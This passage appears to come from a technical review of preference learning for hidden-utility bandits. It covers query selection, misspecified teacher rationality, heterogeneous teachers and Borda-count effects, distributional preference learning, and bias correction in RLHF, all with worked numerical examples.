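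The simulations drew on five pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta. Participants took an average of 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison and made mistakes about 10% of the time. In the main tests, a simulated user with the same error rate answered 25 questions before each of three new batches of experiments, for a total of 75 questions, which would take a person roughly 15 minutes. The test problems, which included vehicle safety and car cab design, had three to nine outcomes.

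The two versions of the EUBO method reached higher utilities than all the alternatives except an agent that knew the true utility function. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch worked about as well as spreading them over three sessions. In MCBUL's results, by contrast, spacing the questions evenly beat asking them all at the start. But the agent here had already tested 16 or 32 designs before its first question, so it had some data on which outcomes were achievable.

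Lin and colleagues fixed the number of questions in advance, which is reasonable when an experiment takes days and a question takes ten seconds. But a HUB agent that used 75 turns for questions at γ = 0.99 would lose more than half of its possible utility.

### Showing only real outcomes

Asking users to compare hypothetical outcomes can disappoint them, because they may say they prefer a car that is both very light and very safe and later learn that no such car exists. For this reason, *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) lets the agent ask only about outcomes it has already observed. This still leaves plenty of questions, since 32 experiments give 496 pairs to compare.

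Wang and colleagues also replace the Gaussian process for utility with eight small neural networks. A Gaussian process can't easily use the fact that better outcomes have higher utility, and may predict that making a car safer lowers its utility. They make every weight in their networks positive, so that raising an outcome should raise the predicted utility. This is guaranteed only if the function applied at each node is also increasing. They use Swish, which decreases slightly for inputs below about −1.28, so small exceptions are possible.

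The networks learn from comparisons through the *hinge loss*,

max{ 0, 1 − α( g(preferred) − g(other) ) },

where α is a positive number that the networks also learn. With α = 1, the loss is 0 if a network scores the preferred outcome at least 1 higher, and 2 if it scores that outcome 1 lower. The eight networks start from different random weights, and the agent uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Comparisons don't fix the scale of utility, so it first rescales the networks' predictions to make them comparable.

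When choosing a question, the agent treats the utilities of the two outcomes as independent. If each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected value of the better one is 5.56. Ordinary EUBO would give a lower value if the networks' predictions for the two outcomes tended to rise and fall together. The independent version usually did better when the user's answers were noisy, possibly because the networks had learned false correlations between outcomes.

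Wang and colleagues tested the method 20 times on each of six problems. The agent started with 16 or 32 experiments and 10 or 20 comparisons, then alternated between one new experiment and one new comparison. The noise in the user's answers was small, so the user picked the better outcome 84% of the time when the utility gap was 0.1 and almost always when it was 0.3.

The networks found better designs than the Gaussian process on all six problems, with regret below 0.001 in the best cases. On the one problem where utility was a weighted sum, a simple linear model did slightly better than the networks. The Gaussian process did worse partly because of the restriction to observed outcomes, but it still trailed the networks when hypothetical outcomes were allowed. Removing either the positive weights or the ensemble made the networks perform worse. Without the positive weights they still beat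 the Gaussian process, so their success doesn't depend entirely on the assumption that more is better.

### When the agent can see the utility

*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies a similar problem that lacks the main difficulty of a HUB. After recommending a hotel, the agent sees the hotel's ratings for things like price and cleanliness, and the user's overall score. The overall score is the utility, so every pull provides evidence about what the user wants.

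Users also volunteer their priorities before each recommendation. A user who asks for a "cheap and clean hotel" ranks price first and cleanliness second. The agent assumes that a measurement with a higher weight is more likely to come first, following an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer lists.

Cao and colleagues prove that rankings alone aren't enough to learn which hotel is best. Adding the same number to every weight leaves the probability of each ranking unchanged but can change which hotel is best. Suppose one hotel scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. The first is better by 0.4 for a user with weights of 1 and 0, but the second is better by 0.2 for a user with weights of 3 and 2. An agent that never saw the overall scores couldn't tell these users apart, so its regret would grow in proportion to time for at least one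 of them.

In a HUB, the probabilities of an arm's outputs sum to 1, so adding a constant to every utility raises every arm's expected utility equally and leaves the best arm unchanged. Hotel ratings have no fixed total, so adding a positive constant to the weight on every rating raises the scores of hotels with higher totals more, which can change which hotel is best.

Cao and colleagues use the rankings to learn the relative sizes of the weights and the overall scores to learn the missing constant. For N users and T rounds, regret is then at most of order N√(T log T), compared with N√T · log T for an earlier method that learned only from the scores. Ignoring constants, the new bound is about a third of the earlier one at T = 20,000.

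Their algorithm also had the lowest regret in tests on TripAdvisor hotel reviews and BeerAdvocate beer reviews. The earlier method still learned which options each user liked, but more slowly.

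## When the model of the teacher is wrong

A hidden-utility bandit (HUB) agent never sees a score that could show it has misunderstood a teacher. It assumes it knows each teacher's rationality parameter β, that mistakes follow the logistic curve, and that all teachers share one utility function. If one of these assumptions is false, further answers can make the agent more confident in a wrong conclusion. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from related problems, because the simulated teachers in published HUB tests follow the assumed model.

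### A wrong value of β

Suppose a teacher's true parameter is β but the agent believes it is β̂. The agent divides by β̂ when it converts the teacher's choices into a utility gap, so with enough answers it infers

Δ̂ = (β/β̂) × Δ.

If an agent thinks a teacher is twice as reliable as they really are, it estimates every gap between utilities at half its true size. If the paper recommender knew that Theory papers were worth 1, it would estimate Benchmark papers at 3 instead of 5 and Application papers at 4.5 instead of 8. It would then value ICLR at 3.8 a day instead of 6.6 and ICML at 3.3 instead of 5.6, so it would still pick the right conference. The agent picks the right arm from any set, as long as the same factor shrinks every gap.

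*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, a 2025 paper on a mechanism for getting people to report their preferences honestly, bounds this kind of error. If the true value is β and the assumed value is β̂, each gap is off by |β̂ − β|/β̂ of its true size. When the true β is 0.5, assuming 1 gives an error of half the gap, while assuming 0.25 gives an error as large as the gap.

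The best arm can change when the error affects only some of the gaps. Suppose the recommender has the correct values for Benchmark and Theory papers, and needs to learn whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6. It queries a professor and assumes that β = 1. Under that assumption, the professor would prefer Application to Benchmark papers 95% of the time if Application papers are worth 8, and 73% of the time if they are worth 6. They are actually worth 8, but the professor's β is 0.3, so the professor prefers them 71% of the time. With more answers, the recommender assigns more and more probability to 6, and it recommends the wrong conference.

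A wrong β also distorts the decision to ask. In the earlier example, one perfect answer about Application papers was worth a fee of up to 4.1. If the recommender had halved every gap, it would ask only if the fee were at most 1.55.

Overestimating β can also make the agent stop asking too soon. If a taste-tester has β = 0.1 and the fruits differ by 6, each answer is right 65% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 0.5 is 95% sure after one answer. With the correct β, it would be that sure only when one fruit was five answers ahead.

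When there are several teachers, the agent may trust the wrong one. Suppose one taste-tester has β = 0.5 and another has 0.1, but the agent has the two values swapped. If it asks each tester once, they disagree 37% of the time. When they do, the agent sides with the less reliable tester and is wrong 92% of the time.

More data doesn't remove the problem. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a program that infers goals from demonstrations, using four values of β for demonstrators who range from random to optimal. With more demonstrations, the choice of β explained more of the variation in the results.

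One repair is to learn β and the utilities together, as *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) does for groups of online workers. It allows β to range from −1 to 1, and a worker with a negative β usually picks the worse output. The HUB model doesn't allow for such teachers, so its agent would learn their ranking backwards. But even when β can be negative, the answers depend only on β multiplied by the utility gap between the outputs. Flipping the sign of every β and every utility gap would reverse the ranking without changing any predictions, so the learner has to assume something about which workers usually pick the better output.

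### How much a small modelling error matters

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate a model of human behaviour must be. Their learner watches demonstrations instead of asking for comparisons. They measure the error in its model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the model predicts and what the person does.

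Their first result is that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of them can be almost exactly right in every situation and still give a squared error in the inferred reward that is more than half the largest possible. But the proof uses a strange demonstrator, whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data. A HUB teacher has only two possible answers, so this construction doesn't apply.

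Their second result limits the damage. If the probability of each action is a strongly log-concave function of the reward parameters, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the estimate moves away from the best one. In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident demonstrators, the error in the reward fell steadily as the model improved. The same happened with a model of ten real people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. Freedman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that reward learning is highly sensitive to such mistakes, but Hong and colleagues themselves draw the more optimistic conclusion that better models of people should give better rewards.

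In a HUB, c can be very small. When a teacher with β = 1 compares outputs whose utilities differ by 7, the logistic curve is so flat that c is at most about 0.0009, which makes 2/c at least about 2,200. A small error in the model of the teacher could therefore matter a great deal.

For example, suppose a professor with β = 1 answers one question in fifty by tossing a coin. The table shows the gaps an agent would infer from unlimited answers if it didn't know about the coin tosses.

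| Comparison | True gap | Share of wins | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application over Benchmark | 3 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| Benchmark over Theory | 4 | 97.2% | 3.56 |
| Application over Theory | 7 | 98.9% | 4.51 |

The naive algorithm measures every gap from Theory papers, so it puts the gap between Application and Benchmark papers at only 0.95 (4.51 − 3.56). It therefore chooses ICML, and further exploration would not correct the error. Maximum likelihood fits all three comparisons together and estimates the gaps at about 2.7 and 3.3, which leads to the right choice of conference.

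### Several teachers treated as one

Some systems pool many people's answers and fit a single teacher to them. Suppose half the answers come from Professor 1, who tosses a coin, and half from Professor 3, who is almost never wrong. The better paper in each pair then wins about 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. A single logistic teacher can't fit these answers, because its odds multiply. If the odds are 3 to 1 for Application papers over a middle type, and 3 to 1 for the middle type over Theory papers, they must be 9 to 1 for Application papers over Theory papers. In the pooled answers, those odds are also only about 3 to 1.

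*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are mixtures of logistic teachers that no single logistic teacher can represent. Its example has two people who assign utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4 to the same three outputs. The discrepancy can be small. With a single logistic teacher, the odds between the best and worst outputs would be the product of the odds for the two neighbouring pairs, which is 11.3 to 1 in this example. The true odds are 11.0 to 1.

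If the teachers differ only in reliability, a single fitted teacher still ranks the outputs correctly, but the gaps between their fitted utilities are wrong. If the teachers have different utilities, the ranking can be wrong too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted utilities rank outputs by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This is because the best fit matches each output's predicted number of wins to its actual number, and outputs with higher fitted utilities have more predicted wins.

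Suppose five taste-testers compare three fruits without making mistakes, and the agent asks about every pair equally often.

| Fruit | Utility to three testers | Utility to the other two | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 80% |
| Banana | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 40% |
| Cherry | 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 30% |

Bananas have the highest average utility, but apples win the most comparisons. If each fruit has its own machine, an agent that fits one teacher will always use the apple machine and lose an average of 1.6 utility per turn. Testers' mistakes don't change this, since the shares would be 66%, 52% and 32% if every tester had β = 1.

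Except with unusual distributions, the two rankings agree when people's departures from the average are independent of each other and follow the same distribution for every output. They tend to disagree when a minority cares strongly about one output, as in the banana example.

Borda count also depends on which pairs people compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three outputs. One group's utilities for the outputs are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second output has the highest average. But if the third output's share of the sample rises from 2% to 4%, the first output moves to the top of the fitted ranking. In a HUB, changing the query profile could change the ranking in the same way, even if nobody's preferences changed.

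They also estimated utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option came up could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136.

### Finding out who disagrees

If the agent doesn't know who gave each answer, more answers can't solve this problem. In the earlier group of three testers with β = 1, two preferred bananas by 1.5 and the third preferred apples by 4, so a randomly chosen tester picked the apple 45% of the time. If all three had preferred bananas by 0.2, a randomly chosen tester would also pick it 45% of the time. Apples have the higher average utility in the first group and bananas in the second, but the agent can't tell the groups apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result for error-free answers, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous choice rule.

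Knowing which answers came from the same person can help the agent tell the two groups apart. If it asked one tester the same question twice, the answers would match 79% of the time in the first group and 51% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how much people differ, and then partly correct the fitted policy. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that separate pairs are not enough to identify hidden types of people and rankings of at least three outputs are needed.

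A second repair uses only unanimous answers. If everyone has β = 1, the odds that a unanimous group chose the apple are exp(sum of their gaps). In the first group the gaps are −1.5, −1.5 and 4, so the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of apples, which agrees with the average utility. But the three testers agree only 4.5% of the time. In a HUB, where each answer uses up a turn, getting one unanimous verdict would take about 67 turns.

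Shirali and colleagues tested this with a language model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. They also prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a policy directly on the comparisons can converge on the right policy only if it ignores every disagreement. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids discarding the disagreements.

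This last approach would suit a HUB, because the agent knows which teacher it asked. With three teachers, three outputs and ten possible values for each output, it could store one belief per teacher over 1,000 utility functions. However, a less reliable teacher with strong preferences gives the same answers as a more reliable teacher with weaker ones. The average therefore depends on the β the agent assigns to each teacher, and a mistake in β gives some teachers' preferences too much weight.

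### Learning a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a repair for cases where the agent has only anonymous answers. *Distributional preference learning* gives each output a range of possible utilities instead of one number. In one version, output i has a mean μ_i and a standard deviation s_i, and

Pr(i over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s_i suggests that people disagree about the output, or that something the model can't see affects their answers. The share of the variation in utility that the outputs themselves explain is r², which falls when hidden differences matter more.

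This version of the method was tested on HH-RLHF, where some raters had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The method gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The lower r² revealed the conflict without data on which instructions the raters had followed.

They also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of their method, which gives a probability to each of a list of utility values, did so for 32.1%. The rate fell to 13.4% when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average, so the improvement came from caution about disputed responses. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either way of scoring, slightly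 below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

A cautious agent may not maximise average utility. In the fruit table, bananas are better on average, but they have the widest spread and their lowest value is 2, while the lowest value for apples is 3. A cautious agent would therefore choose apples. A designer can use the method to see where people disagree, but it can't recover information missing from the anonymous answers.

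### When the assumed options don't fit

An agent can also be wrong about the form of the utility function. The multi-objective agent that considered only weighted sums kept choosing a lopsided arm over the balanced one, no matter how often it asked the teacher. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by assuming only that utility lies between 0 and 1. Its learner must choose from a limited set of decision rules, which may not include one that makes the best decision in every situation.

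For example, a program that reads road signs may have to choose between a rule that misreads some stop signs and one that misreads some post-boxes. An ordinary comparison shows which reading of a given sign is better, but not which mistake is worse. The program can therefore keep losing a constant amount of utility per decision, no matter how many comparisons it receives.

The paper recommender has the same difficulty with Professor 3, whose answers rank the paper types but don't reveal the gaps. A question about groups of papers would solve this. The expected utility of ICLR minus that of ICML is

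0.2 × (3 × Application + Theory − 4 × Benchmark),

so the recommender could ask whether three Application papers and a Theory paper are worth more than four Benchmark papers. If Application papers are worth 8, the first group wins by 25 to 20. If they are worth 6, it loses by 19 to 20. A perfect teacher could settle the choice of conference with one answer.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that comparisons of groups of k decisions reduce the extra loss to order 1/k, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Their algorithm first finds the most serious mistake. It then estimates how serious every other mistake is as a fraction of that one, and each answer halves the range of possible values. With groups of 16, three answers per situation locate the fraction to within an eighth. With groups of ten, no question can distinguish a mistake 95% as serious as the worst from one 99% as serious.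 If some available rule is right in every sampled situation, the learner has no extra loss even without knowing how serious each mistake is.

Group questions also protect against a wrong β. The learner needs only the order of the two groups, so it can repeat a question and take the majority answer, provided each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. However, people may find large groups hard to compare. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes and biases could increase with k, but their analysis doesn't include this.

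### Biased or partly informed teachers

More answers average out random mistakes but not a consistent bias. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An agent that asked a thousand of these people would become very sure of the wrong answer.

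Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust β for each answer. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the person's choice, and the method then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, an answer with D = 0.7 gets β = 0.12, and one with D = 0.3 gets 0.88.

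The experiments used two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, and the biased response was normally marked as preferred in three of every four labels. Language models trained with the adjustment chose unbiased responses more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

When a question gets three biased answers for every sound one, the fitted utilities rank the options correctly only if the adjustment gives the biased answers less than a third of the β of the sound ones. The method therefore depends on telling the two kinds apart. Lowering β equally for all the answers would make things worse, because the learner would infer a larger gap from the same frequencies. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the language model's judgements, so some knowledge of the right answers has to come from elsewhere.

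*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic problem that some answers don't reflect any underlying preference, so collecting more of them can't reveal one.

A teacher may also pay attention to some comparisons and not others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that this can reverse the fitted ranking. Suppose a professor finds Application papers hard to judge and is right only 55% of the time when comparing them with either other kind, but 95% of the time when comparing Benchmark with Theory papers. Application papers win a majority against both other kinds, yet their average share of wins is 55%, compared with 70% for Benchmark papers. A model with a single fitted β would put Benchmark papers first and lead the recommender to ICML. More answers would help here if the agent looked at each pair separately, because the majority answer is right for every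 pair.

They wouldn't help if the professor never saw the relevant part of a paper. If relevance depended on an appendix and the professor read only abstracts, the agent would learn which abstracts were better. It would need to show the professor the appendix or ask someone who had read it.

### Whose answers count

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could track teachers' seniority, education or cultural background. Biased estimates might lead the agent to ask some groups too rarely and miss their perspectives. Fees could have a similar effect if expert teachers charge more because they belong to privileged groups. To guard against this, Freedman and colleagues suggest fairness constraints on how the agent distributes its questions, and audits of the β estimates for demographic bias.

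Assuming that all teachers share one utility function makes this problem more likely. In the fruit table, an agent that had concluded apples were best would see the two banana lovers contradict it almost every time. The published formula for estimating β would give them a negative value. β can't be negative in a HUB, so the closest allowed value would be zero, which treats their answers as random. The agent would then have no reason to ask them anything again, and would get no evidence that could correct its mistake.

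A fairness constraint on questions wouldn't be enough in this case. The agent could ask the banana lovers their full share of questions, but with β = 0 their answers wouldn't change its belief. The agent would have to give them their own utility function, and someone would have to decide how much to weight their preferences.

Audits are easier when there is a right answer to check against. A hospital can compare a COVID-19 test with a patient's later diagnosis, so a low β means that the test is often wrong. Taste in fruit has no right answer, so a low β may only mean that the tester disagrees with the majority.
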